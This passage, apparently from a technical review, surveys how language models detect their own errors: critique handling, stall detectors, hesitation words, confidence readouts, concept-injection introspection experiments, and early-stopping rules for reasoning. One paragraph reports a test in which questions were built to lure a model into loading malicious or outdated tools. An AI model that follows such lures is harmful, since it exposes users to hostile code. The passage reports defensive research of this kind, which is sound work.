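The smallest of these models abandoned its answer after almost any critique, while the Gemma model tended to keep its answer whether the critique was valid or not. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model was more selective, and its certainty seemed to help. It abandoned 22% of its right answers when it had been relatively confident in them, and 51% when it had not. However, a critique was valid exactly when the answer was wrong, so a model could do well by detecting whether its own answer was right, without judging the critique.

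A further test kept the critique the same but added a panel of reviewers who voted 5–2 against what the critique implied. The Qwen model's *d*′ fell from 1.53 to −0.10, so it no longer separated good critiques from bad, and the Gemma model's fell from 1.48 to 0.60. Votes without reasons may be some evidence, but here they made the models rely less on an argument they could have checked.

One proposed remedy is to track trust in a source separately from the model's own confidence. Unlu (2026), in *Know When to Trust the Skill*, tried this with prompts for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 50 questions designed to lead the model to load a malicious or outdated tool, the full system chose correctly every time and the plain model never did. Removing the check on the source's trustworthiness halved the score, but removing the separation between trust and confidence changed nothing. The results therefore support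 checking sources but leave the value of the separation untested.

### Agents that stop making progress

Repeated actions are the easiest sign of a stall to detect. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a detector that compares recent actions and their results. It halts the run if, for example, the same action produces the same result four times in a row or an error three times in a row, or if the agent alternates between the same two steps. Halting limits the cost but does not solve the problem.

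Such a rule needs no access to the model's internal states, but repetition is an unreliable sign of lack of progress. An agent that keeps checking whether a slow build has finished may be behaving sensibly. The detector would also miss the coding agent that made three different edits without effect, because no two of its actions were the same. The number of failing tests would be a better signal there, or how much the agent has learned about the bug since its last useful result. This is learning progress again, measured over a single task, and it has the same weakness, because an agent investigating a difficult bug may show no measurable progress until it finds the cause.

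### What hesitation words reveal

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "hmm" in their chains of thought and then check a step or go back to an earlier one. If these words showed that the model had found a problem, they could be used to detect confusion with little computation. They might instead be a stylistic habit, learned from training examples or rewarded along with correct answers.

The two explanations predict different results when the model is prevented from writing the words. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* and found that reasoning chains became 27% to 51% shorter in five families of models, without a meaningful loss of performance. But in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that suppressing words such as "hmm", "wait" and "therefore" harmed performance. They also found that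 these words tend to appear where the model's internal state suddenly carries more information about the correct answer.

The findings are compatible if some hesitation words accompany real checks and others are padding. A model can also check its work without saying so, so blocking a word may not stop the check. To detect confusion, the words would have to appear more often after errors than after sound steps, and neither result shows that they do. Counting them is therefore a poor way to detect confusion. A passage that identifies a particular faulty step is better evidence, because someone can test whether that step is wrong.

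People rarely say that they are confused. D'Mello and Graesser found only one explicit statement of confusion in 1,167 responses to a computer tutor, although the learners were often confused. Slower and less connected answers were better signs of confusion.

### Prompts for self-monitoring

A developer can instruct a model to look for problems instead of waiting for it to notice them. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) wrote prompts that take the model through three phases: planning its approach, tracking its reasoning and checking for mistakes as it works, and reviewing the result. They compared these prompts with simpler ones, including a request to reason step by step.

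Volunteers judged 580 pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, without knowing which prompt had produced each answer. They recorded what happened after each initial error.

| | Three-phase prompts | All simpler prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 24 | 43 |
| Acknowledged a possible error | 15 | 22 |
| Diagnosed it correctly | 14 | 12 |
| Attempted a fix | 13 | 20 |
| Improved the answer | 12 | 7 |

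The model recovered from half of its errors with the three-phase prompts and from 16% with the simpler ones. The main difference was in diagnosis. With the simpler prompts, the model acknowledged a possible error about half the time but often misidentified it, and only 7 of its 20 attempted fixes helped, compared with 12 of 13 with the three-phase prompts.

These are small numbers, and the errors were not matched for difficulty. The step-by-step prompt alone led to 3 recoveries from 12 errors, so its difference from the three-phase prompts could easily be due to chance. The better recovery also had little effect on overall accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 91.7% with either the three-phase prompts or the plain one. On a test of correcting faulty reasoning, its score rose from 79.0% to 82.6%, but an older self-reflection prompt did equally well.

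The prompts lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 80.7% to 69.6% for Llama-3-8B, a model without built-in reasoning. Elenjical and colleagues suspect that following the phases interfered with the mathematics. They also tried having the model decide in advance which questions needed the full procedure. This cut Llama's accuracy on the error-correction test from 68.1% to 57.3%, apparently because the model underestimated the difficulty of short questions. Conflict monitoring avoids this mistake by detecting difficulty during the attempt.

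### Choosing a response

An error detector's value depends on what the agent does next. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) notes that even a very accurate detector may not improve a system's answers, since knowing that an answer is wrong does not supply the right one. A weak detector can be good enough if the agent's response corrects errors well. Shakarian describes a system for turning word problems into equations that asks a more powerful model to correct suspected errors. Only 48.8% of the answers it flagged were wrong, yet its overall accuracy was 87.7%.

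Backtracking helped Theron's models when the step they doubted was wrong but hurt them when it was sound, so an agent should try to locate the fault before it goes back.

The evidence for restarting is more mixed. Restarting helped the grid-world learners because their old knowledge had become wrong, but in ExTra, restarting without the novelty bonus reduced success over many attempts. A stalled agent probably needs a different method or new information more than another attempt of the same kind.

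An agent that finds a contradiction needs evidence about which side is right. It can run a test or consult a source independent of both sides. If the instructions contradict each other, as when two documents require different behaviour from the same function, further reasoning will not reveal what the developer wants, so the agent has to ask.

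## How certainty is read from a language model, and how far it can be trusted

A language model does not output a measure of its certainty by default, so an agent that uses one has to derive it from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, the agreement among repeated answers, the model's assessment of its own answer, or the model's hidden states. These methods differ in how much computation they need and which errors they miss.

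### Token probabilities

Before it writes each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, but this makes long answers look doubtful. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, while two tokens at 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Researchers therefore often average over the *n* tokens:

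score = exp[(1/*n*) × Σ ln P(token)]

The long answer now scores 0.9 and the short one 0.85, so the ranking has reversed. The entropy of the model's choice of next token is another measure based on the same probabilities.

These measures need almost no extra computation because the model already calculates the probabilities. However, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) point out in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that users of most deployed models cannot see these probabilities.

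Token probabilities also mix doubt about the answer with doubt about the wording. When asked who wrote a book, a model may strongly favor one author but split its probability between giving the name alone and writing a full sentence. The problem is smaller when the format fixes the wording. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format.

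### Agreement among samples

Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and see whether the answers agree. Suppose a model gives these five answers when asked who wrote *Frankenstein*:

1. Mary Shelley
2. Mary Shelley
3. Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley
4. It was written by Mary Shelley
5. Percy Shelley

If only identical text counts as agreement, the most common answer has a share of 0.4. The entropy over the four different texts is 1.92 bits, close to the maximum of 2.32 bits for five different answers. The model looks very unsure, although four of its five answers name the same person.

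Farquhar and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*. Their method puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, a judgment that a second language model can make. It then computes the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × log₂ P(group)

The five answers form a group of four and a group of one. Agreement is now 0.8, and semantic entropy is 0.72 bits.

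If token probabilities are available, the method can weight the groups by them instead of counting answers. Suppose the model gives "Mary Shelley" a probability of 0.5 and each of the other three texts 0.1. The groups then total 0.7 and 0.1, which become 0.875 and 0.125 after rescaling to sum to 1. The entropy falls to 0.54 bits.

Generating five samples takes about five times as much computation as generating one answer, and grouping them requires comparing up to ten pairs, each in both directions. The method can also separate two answers that may both be right, such as "She was born in London" and "She was born in England", because the first implies the second but not the reverse.

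A more serious limitation is that Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors, where a model gives different wrong answers on different attempts. If all five answers had been "Percy Shelley", agreement would be 1 and semantic entropy 0. Drawing more samples would not expose a mistake that the model makes every time. Liu and colleagues cite research that found such high-certainty hallucinations consistently across models and tasks.

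### The model's verdict on its answer

Kadavath and colleagues also showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They measured certainty as the probability that the model gave to "true". This removes most of the problem with wording, because the model chooses between the same two words however the answer is phrased. The method requires one short extra step and access to token probabilities. The models judged an answer better when they could first see several of their other attempts at the question.

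Verbal confidence is simpler still. The model writes a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certain", which takes a few tokens and works with any model. But the percentages often cluster near the top of the scale, as they did in Theron's experiments.

Both methods rely on the model that produced the answer. If the model has learned that Percy Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*, that error may produce both the wrong answer and high certainty in it.

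### Probes trained on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's hidden states whether its answer is right. To train one, researchers collect answers that they have marked right or wrong, record the hidden state *h* at a fixed position for each, and fit the weights *w* and *b* in

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

A probe needs labelled answers and access to the model's internals, but once trained it adds very little computation per answer.

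A confidence probe may, however, learn a shortcut. If most of the history questions in the training data were easy, it could score well by recognising history questions. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found shortcuts of this kind in a related experiment. Earlier researchers had shown that Llama-3.1-8B could learn from examples to predict labels derived from its own hidden states, and took this as evidence of introspection. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the input words alone, before the model had processed them, and these predicted the labels at least as well. Anyone who trains a confidence probe can run the same check by comparing the probe with a classifier trained only on the text of the questions.

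A probe can also find information that the model does not use. At some positions, Kumaran and colleagues could tell from the hidden states whether the model's answer was correct, but altering those states did not change the model's stated confidence.

### How well the readouts perform

Kumaran and colleagues compared token probability with verbal confidence in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from 2025. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues tested 12 models on 38 tasks that ranged from coding to moral judgment. After each answer, the model rated its confidence and six other things on a scale from 1 to 10, including the effort the task took and its own ability to do the task. The table shows some results from both studies.

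| Readout | Model and questions | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | Gemma 3 27B, trivia | 0.75 | – |
| Verbal confidence in named categories | Gemma 3 27B, trivia | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Verbal confidence from 0 to 9 | Gemma 3 27B, a separate set | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Verbal confidence in each of four guesses | GPT-5.2 mini, mixed tasks | 0.89 | – |
| Self-rated ability | Claude Sonnet 4.5, mixed tasks | 0.89 | – |

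A model can get a good AUROC on a mixture of easy and hard tasks just by recognising which tasks are hard, so the higher figures on mixed tasks do not prove that GPT and Claude assess their own reliability better than Gemma does. AUROC can be much lower on a narrower task, such as reviewing finished patches, where GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.58.

A more accurate model is not necessarily better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Cacioli ranked 20 models on both abilities, and one ranking was largely the reverse of the other.

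### How a model computes verbal confidence

Kumaran and colleagues found strong evidence that Gemma assesses each answer while writing it and retrieves the assessment later, rather than working out its confidence only when asked. The crucial position was the line break immediately after the answer. Gemma processes text from left to right, so at that point it cannot yet use a request for confidence that comes later in the prompt.

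In one experiment, researchers replaced the hidden state at the line break after a high-confidence answer with the one from the same position after a low-confidence answer. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two answers of similar confidence caused some general disruption but no comparable shift, so the hidden state there seems to carry information about confidence and not only about the particular answer.

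Another experiment traced how the information travels. When the researchers stopped the position that produces the confidence figure from drawing on the question and answer, the figure changed in about 10% of trials, no more than when they blocked its access to an irrelevant position. Blocking its access to the line break changed the figure in up to 21% of trials with a short prompt but had no effect with a longer one, perhaps because the information could travel through the intervening words.

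Verbal confidence also reflects more than token probability. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret stated confidence as a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, average token probability was still better at distinguishing correct answers from errors, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71 for stated confidence. Because the two signals overlap so little, an agent might detect more errors by combining them.

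In most of these experiments, the model could not reason before it answered. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, the line break again held information about confidence, but so did much of the reasoning text, so disrupting the line break alone had little effect.

### Effort and ability as better questions

Confidence was rarely the most informative of the seven ratings that Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected. On the harder tasks, the best rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 6.7 AUROC points for proprietary models and 8.9 for open ones. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best rating after seeing the results. But the best rating was not random, since it was nearly always effort or ability. Ratings of pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to the model's goals added little.

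A high effort rating predicts failure, much as people are less confident about items that demand more study. Effort ratings were also less overoptimistic than confidence ratings. On hard tasks, confidence remained much more miscalibrated than effort, even in large models.

The effort rating still helped to predict failure when the researchers controlled for the length of the prompt and response, and largely did so when they controlled for outside ratings of difficulty. This suggests that the rating reflects more than a long answer or an obviously difficult question. Larger models also reported less effort on the same tasks, which makes sense if the rating depends on the model as well as the question. These results don't establish that the model measures its own processing, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues take no position on whether it does.

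Asking about effort usually gave the best predictions on reasoning tasks, while asking about confidence and ability worked better on recall tasks, where a model can fail to remember a name without any effort.

Developers with labelled answers can also combine the ratings. On hard tasks, a trained combination raised AUROC over confidence alone by an average of 0.107 for proprietary models and 0.169 for open ones. A plain average of the ratings lowered AUROC by about 0.1, because the uninformative ratings diluted the rest.

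### What makes confidence unreliable

A readout that works on one subject may fail on another. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. The predictions partly carried over to new tasks but were less well calibrated there. Failure is also inherently harder to predict on some kinds of task. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that models' ratings predicted failure better on factual recall than on multi-step reasoning, and better on questions with an objective answer than on matters of judgment. If a developer uses trivia questions to set the threshold at which a model seeks help, many errors in a long calculation could therefore go uncaught.

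The wording of the request can also change the measured quality of the same model's confidence. Asking for several guesses with a confidence for each, or for a confidence at each step of a solution, worked better than simply asking for a rating. Effort and ability ratings worked about as well as these more elaborate prompts, or better, without the extra text.

The effects of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, are less clear. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite studies of models trained on human ratings in which verbal confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues cite other studies that found the opposite. The results may differ because the studies used different models or question formats, so testing both readouts on the model in use is safer than assuming either is better. Further reinforcement learning can also make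 token probabilities less informative, as it did in Jin and colleagues' experiments.

Longer reasoning can increase a model's false confidence. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Mei and colleagues (2025) that reasoning models are overconfident, particularly in wrong answers, and become more so as they reason for longer. Liu and colleagues describe related work in which reasoning models reinforced their errors when they reflected on them. A likely reason is that a model treats its earlier steps as evidence. If an early step is wrong, every later step that builds on it is consistent with it, and the answer looks better supported than it is. A rise in confidence during reasoning is therefore weak evidence of progress unless something new caused it, such as a test result or an independent calculation.

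### Asking a model about a planted concept

Verbal confidence would be easier to trust if models could generally observe and report their own internal states. This is hard to test through conversation, because a model trained on many human descriptions of introspection can imitate them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore changed the internal states directly and checked whether the model's reports changed to match.

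The method, called concept injection, first records a model's activations in response to a request such as "Tell me about dust", then subtracts the average for other words. The result, *v*, is a pattern that represents dust. Lindsey adds it to the activations while the model responds to a different prompt:

new activations = old activations + α*v*

where α sets the strength. That prompt explains that a researcher may have injected a thought, and asks whether the model detects one and what it is about. A trial counts as a success only if the model reports an injection and names the concept correctly, and if it reports the injection before mentioning the concept. Otherwise the model could find itself writing about dust and infer the rest from its own text.

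At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Models without post-training gave many false alarms, and none did better than chance. Success also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without describing injection, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the concept.

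In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models, using 821 concepts. The table gives the highest rates at any layer, counting only coherent responses.

| | Detected an injection | Named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

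The absence of false alarms in 30 trials is only moderately reassuring, because a model with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10% would still have about a 5% chance of producing none.

### Objections to the injection results

Injecting a concept into a model might make it more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that a general shift towards "yes" entirely explained the model's apparent detection of injections.

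Lederman and Mahowald used questions that more closely resembled the original. At many layers, the models they tested were as likely to report an injection into another model as into themselves. At one setting where the two rates differed, Qwen still answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it gave either of these answers, so the bias does not fully explain those reports.

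Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama-3.1-8B which one. It was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two injections was stronger 83% of the time. Neither question has a yes-or-no answer, so a bias towards "yes" cannot produce these results. However, the model achieved them only when the injection was in an early layer.

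Another objection is that a model may detect that something is unusual without knowing what. When Qwen detected an injection but named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words, whatever the researchers had injected. Lindsey also got reports of injected thoughts by injecting random patterns, although these had to be stronger and produced reports in only 9 of 100 trials.

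Singh and colleagues then tested whether models can distinguish an altered internal state from an odd prompt. They added a condition in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. Even with a separate answer option for a manipulated prompt, they could not reliably distinguish the two. Introspection therefore explains these models' reports no better than a general sensitivity to irregularities does.

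A model's failure to report an injected concept can also mislead, because the model may still have detected it. In *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters usually denied that a concept had been injected, but there were clear signs of detection inside the model that faded in the last layers. Adding accurate information to the prompt about how AI introspection might work raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model also got better at identifying which of nine concepts had been injected, and its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61, out of a possible 3.17. This is some evidence that this model, at least, can access the content of an injected concept as well as detect that an injection occurred.

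In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reran several of these experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller concludes that other explanations account for much of the apparent introspection in open models, and that companies with stronger private models have to show that theirs are different.

### What injection can reveal about confidence

The injection experiments show that a model's reports can depend on its internal states, and the transplants by Kumaran and colleagues show the same for its reports of confidence. Neither result shows that the confidence is accurate, since an internal signal can cause a model to report 90% confidence when its answer is wrong. An injection is also a large, artificial disturbance, while a model that misremembers a date may be in an ordinary state. A model that detects injections well could therefore be poor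 at detecting its own mistakes.

A model may also have access to only some of its own internal states. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns that Claude can report when asked, and finds that it is less able to report its other representations. If some of the information about an answer's quality lies outside that set, a probe could detect doubt that the model's stated confidence leaves out.

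Conversely, a confidence report can be useful without any introspection. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that correctly reported its own sampling temperature. A different model could infer the temperature just as well from the same text, so the report did not require introspection. Researchers can test confidence similarly by giving a second model the question and answer and asking how likely the answer is to be right. If its estimates have the same AUROC as the first model's, the first model's confidence may reflect only how hard the question looks. An agent could still use that confidence to decide when to check its work.

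## Deciding when to stop a chain of reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and every token takes time and costs money. A certainty estimate could help decide when to stop, but low certainty justifies more reasoning only if that reasoning would improve the answer.

### The value of more thinking

Russell and Wefald made this idea precise in 1991. As *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) explains, an agent should estimate the value of each computation it could perform:

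value of computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of the computation

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and a further round of thinking costs 0.05.

| | Chance of being right now | Chance after more thinking | Value of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| Problem B | 0.8 | 0.95 | +0.10 |

An agent that thought longest about the problems it was least certain of would spend its effort on problem A, where thinking doesn't help, and neglect problem B. The students who spent extra time studying hard word pairs, with little benefit, made a similar mistake.

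Accuracy in problem B can improve only if the agent changes some of its answers. If it always keeps its first answer after checking it, it may feel more certain but will still be right 80% of the time. In *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of Russell and Wefald's work, Liu (1999) lists two cases where computation is pointless: when its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, and when it can make no difference.

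Whether to keep thinking also depends on the stakes. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) defines a parallel quantity that depends on the problem, the agent's best default action and the stakes. If a right answer to problem B were worth only 0.2, more thinking would gain 0.03 but still lose 0.05, so the agent should answer at once.

Neuroscientists have applied the same reasoning to mental effort. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, proposed that the anterior cingulate cortex estimates

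expected value of control = Σ P(outcome | signal, state) × value(outcome) − cost(signal)

In this theory, the signal specifies both which task to pursue and how intensely. Suppose success is worth 1, and a person has a 60% chance of it with no special effort, 80% with moderate effort and 85% with intense effort. If moderate effort carries a penalty of 0.10 and intense effort a penalty of 0.20, the expected values are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.65, so moderate effort is best even though intense effort succeeds more often. The theory builds on conflict monitoring, but conflict is only one of several signs that a task may need more control. Whether the extra control is worth exerting depends on how much reward it would bring. The theory includes a penalty for effort because there is evidence that people avoid demanding tasks and will even give up some reward to do so.

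Both formulas need an estimate of how much further thinking would help. An agent cannot observe this directly, so most methods for language models use a proxy signal.

### From halting units to provisional answers

*EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of stopping on a signal back to adaptive computation time, which Graves introduced in 2016. Graves let a recurrent network, which reads an input one element at a time, repeat its computation on each element. After every repetition, an extra unit outputs a halting probability, and the network moves on to the next element once the sum of these probabilities reaches a threshold just below 1. Outputs of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, for example, would stop it after the third repetition. Training penalises each repetition by an amount the designer chooses, and the network learns when to repeat despite the penalty.

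Most recent methods leave the reasoning model unchanged and check its provisional answers. At a checkpoint, the software copies the reasoning so far, adds the marker that ends the thinking phase, and gets an answer from the model. If the answer doesn't look final, the original chain continues.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give an example from Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model. The model had to work out how old the older of two people will be in ten years, given that their ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. It reasoned for 1,060 tokens.

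| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The correct answer is 109, so the second half of the reasoning did not change the answer. But a rule that stopped when two consecutive answers agreed would have stopped at 128 tokens and answered 99, the person's current age. A rule that required three matching answers would have given the correct answer, but only at 1,024 tokens, which saves almost nothing.

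Researchers have therefore tried other signals, alone and in combination. The simplest is the model's confidence in the provisional answer, usually its average token probability. Three other methods are:

- EAT adds the end-of-thinking marker after each paragraph and measures the entropy of the model's next token. It stops when a running estimate of the variance of this entropy falls below a threshold.
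- ThinkBrake, by Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), needs no provisional answer. At the end of each sentence, it compares the probability of the end-of-thinking marker with that of the most likely alternative. With the setting for Qwen models, it stops when the alternative is no more than about 1.1 times as likely.
- PUMA, which Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) describe in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, uses a small separate model to detect when a reasoning step repeats the one before. It then asks for a provisional answer, and normally stops only if the model gives the same answer with high confidence at two such points.

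EAT comes closest to the value of computation because it measures whether uncertainty is still changing. On a problem like A, where the model is stuck at 50%, the entropy may settle at a high value, and EAT would then stop. A rule that required high confidence would continue until the tokens ran out. EAT saved 12% to 22% of tokens on two mathematics tests without reducing accuracy. It can also run on a small model that reads a larger model's reasoning. The researchers used a local model with 4 billion parameters to stop Claude 3.7 this way.

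In the comparison by Min and colleagues, stopping when answers agreed cut the tokens used by Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking by 90.9%, but average accuracy over five tests fell from 81.7% to 23.2%. PUMA cut tokens by 28.2% with an accuracy of 82.5%. Checking can also increase token use. On graduate-level science questions, a rule that tested confidence at frequent intervals made one model use more than four times as many tokens as full reasoning.

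ThinkBrake saved up to 30% of thinking tokens, but it was less reliable on hard problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 67.2%, although it barely changed on school mathematics.

### Stopping hopeless chains

A rule that waits for confidence can shorten successful reasoning, but much of the waste is elsewhere. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, found that on AIME problems, correct chains averaged 12,000 tokens and incorrect ones more than 25,000. Their method, CoDE-Stop, looks for both success and failure:

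1. At natural breaks, such as a blank line or the word "Wait", it gets a provisional answer and records the average probability of its tokens as the confidence, *c*.
2. It stops if *c* reaches a threshold, which starts at 0.9 and rises to its maximum over the first two steps.
3. Otherwise, it marks step *i* as unstable if 2*c*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ₋₁ is less than 0.55.
4. It adds up the weights of all the unstable steps so far, and stops if the total reaches a second threshold, τ.

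The quantity in the third step is the confidence the model would have at the next reasoning step if the latest change continued. If confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the result is 0.7 and the reasoning step is stable. If confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the result is 0.5 and the reasoning step is unstable, even though its current confidence of 0.7 is higher than the 0.6 in the first example.

The weight of an unstable step is ln(*T*ₖ/*T*ᵢ) + 1, where *T*ᵢ is the step's position in tokens and *T*ₖ is the current position. If unstable steps occur at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, their weights when the model reaches the third are 2.39, 1.69 and 1, for a total of 5.08. Early steps get more weight because they better distinguish good chains from bad ones. Later, confidence tends to rise even in chains that end in a wrong answer.

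CoDE-Stop used 25% to 50% fewer tokens than full reasoning, including the tokens for provisional answers, and balanced accuracy and compute better than earlier stopping rules. Part of the benefit comes from limiting length. Adding a cap of 40 steps to an ordinary confidence rule also reduced the waste, but by less. When Hosseini and colleagues rescaled the weights so that longer chains no longer built up higher totals, the savings almost disappeared. Stopping a hopeless chain saves tokens but does not correct the answer. CoDE-Stop also adjusts τ to the average length of reasoning on each test, which a developer would have to estimate for a new task.

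### Commitment and verdict

Early stopping could also raise accuracy if models often reach a correct answer and then abandon it. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, worked out what one would have to measure to know. They define two probabilities at each point in a chain:

- The commitment, π, is the probability that the provisional answer is correct.
- The verdict, Φ, is the probability that the final answer will be correct if the model continues.

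Stopping a chain of reasoning early improves expected accuracy exactly when its provisional answer is more likely to be right than the answer it would reach by continuing. Suppose two chains each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but the first has a provisional answer with a 75% chance of being right and the second has one with a 25% chance. Stopping the first gains 25 percentage points, while stopping the second loses 25. A perfect estimate of the chance of ending correctly would be 50% for both, so it can't be used on its own to decide which chain to stop.

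The key identity links the gap between the two probabilities to what the rest of the reasoning will do. Let *b*ₛ be the expected change in the commitment at step *s*. Then

πₜ − Φₜ = −E[Σ *b*ₛ], summed over the remaining steps

This holds because the provisional answer becomes the final answer when the chain ends, so the commitment and the verdict are equal at that point. The verdict is therefore today's commitment plus all the changes still expected. If reasoning also has a cost, the value of continuing is

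Φ − π − expected cost

This is the value of computation for a single chain. For problem B, it is 0.95 − 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.10.

The verdict, the estimated chance that a chain will end correctly, has no predictable trend. If an accurate forecaster expected the estimate to rise from 50% to 60% at the next step, the estimate should already be 60%. A steady forecast of success is therefore no evidence that further reasoning is harmless. Many probes learn to estimate the verdict, and they cannot be used to time a stop without an estimate of the commitment as well.

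The commitment alone can also mislead. At 90 points where a model already had the right answer, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence that announced an error and gave a wrong answer. When they stopped the model right after this sentence and forced an answer, it was correct only 32.2% of the time. When they let the model continue, its final answer was correct 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence.

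### How often models abandon a correct answer

Zhou and colleagues measured the gap directly in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. They found 379 chains with a correct provisional answer within the first 2,048 tokens. They ran four new continuations of each chain from the first point where the provisional answer was correct, regardless of how the original chain ended.

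Continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). The losses were concentrated in a few problems. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the correct answer. At the 12 points where the original chain had ended in a wrong answer, only 47.9% of the continuations kept the correct answer.

Even a perfect stopping rule would therefore improve accuracy only slightly. The researchers simulated an oracle that knows the correct answers and stops each chain at its best checkpoint. It raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. The test sets had 110 and 80 chains, so each gain amounts to two questions. The oracle's larger benefit was saving 39% of the tokens. None of the 44 practical rules they tested on the smaller model improved accuracy while using fewer tokens.

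ThinkBrake reported a much larger potential gain, with an oracle that improved average accuracy by 8% and cut thinking tokens by 72%. The study used a different model and additional tests, but its oracle also checked for a correct answer at every sentence, while Zhou and colleagues checked every 512 tokens. More checks give an oracle more chances to find an answer that is right by luck. If each provisional answer had an independent 5% chance of being right, at least one of 50 would be right 92% of the time. The answers in a real chain are not independent, but an oracle with hindsight still gets credit for lucky guesses that no usable rule could identify.

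### Why long reasoning looks worse than it is

Researchers often plot accuracy against the number of reasoning tokens, and the curve may fall at high numbers. Such curves often include only the chains that are still running, and easy problems tend to finish first. The remaining problems therefore tend to be harder, so a fall in accuracy doesn't necessarily show that models switch from correct answers to wrong ones as they reason longer.

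Survivor bias can lower accuracy among running chains even when no answer changes. Suppose four chains are running and three have correct provisional answers, so accuracy is 75%. If two of the correct chains then finish, one of the remaining two is correct, and accuracy among running chains falls to 50%.

Zhou and colleagues separated the two effects by following the same chains from one checkpoint to the next. The table shows changes in MATH-500 accuracy, in percentage points, between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens.

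| Model | Change among running chains | From answers that changed | From chains that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

In all four models, the chains that were still running improved on average. The same happened with two other models and on OlympiadBench, a harder set of problems. The curves fell in places because successful chains had left the sample.

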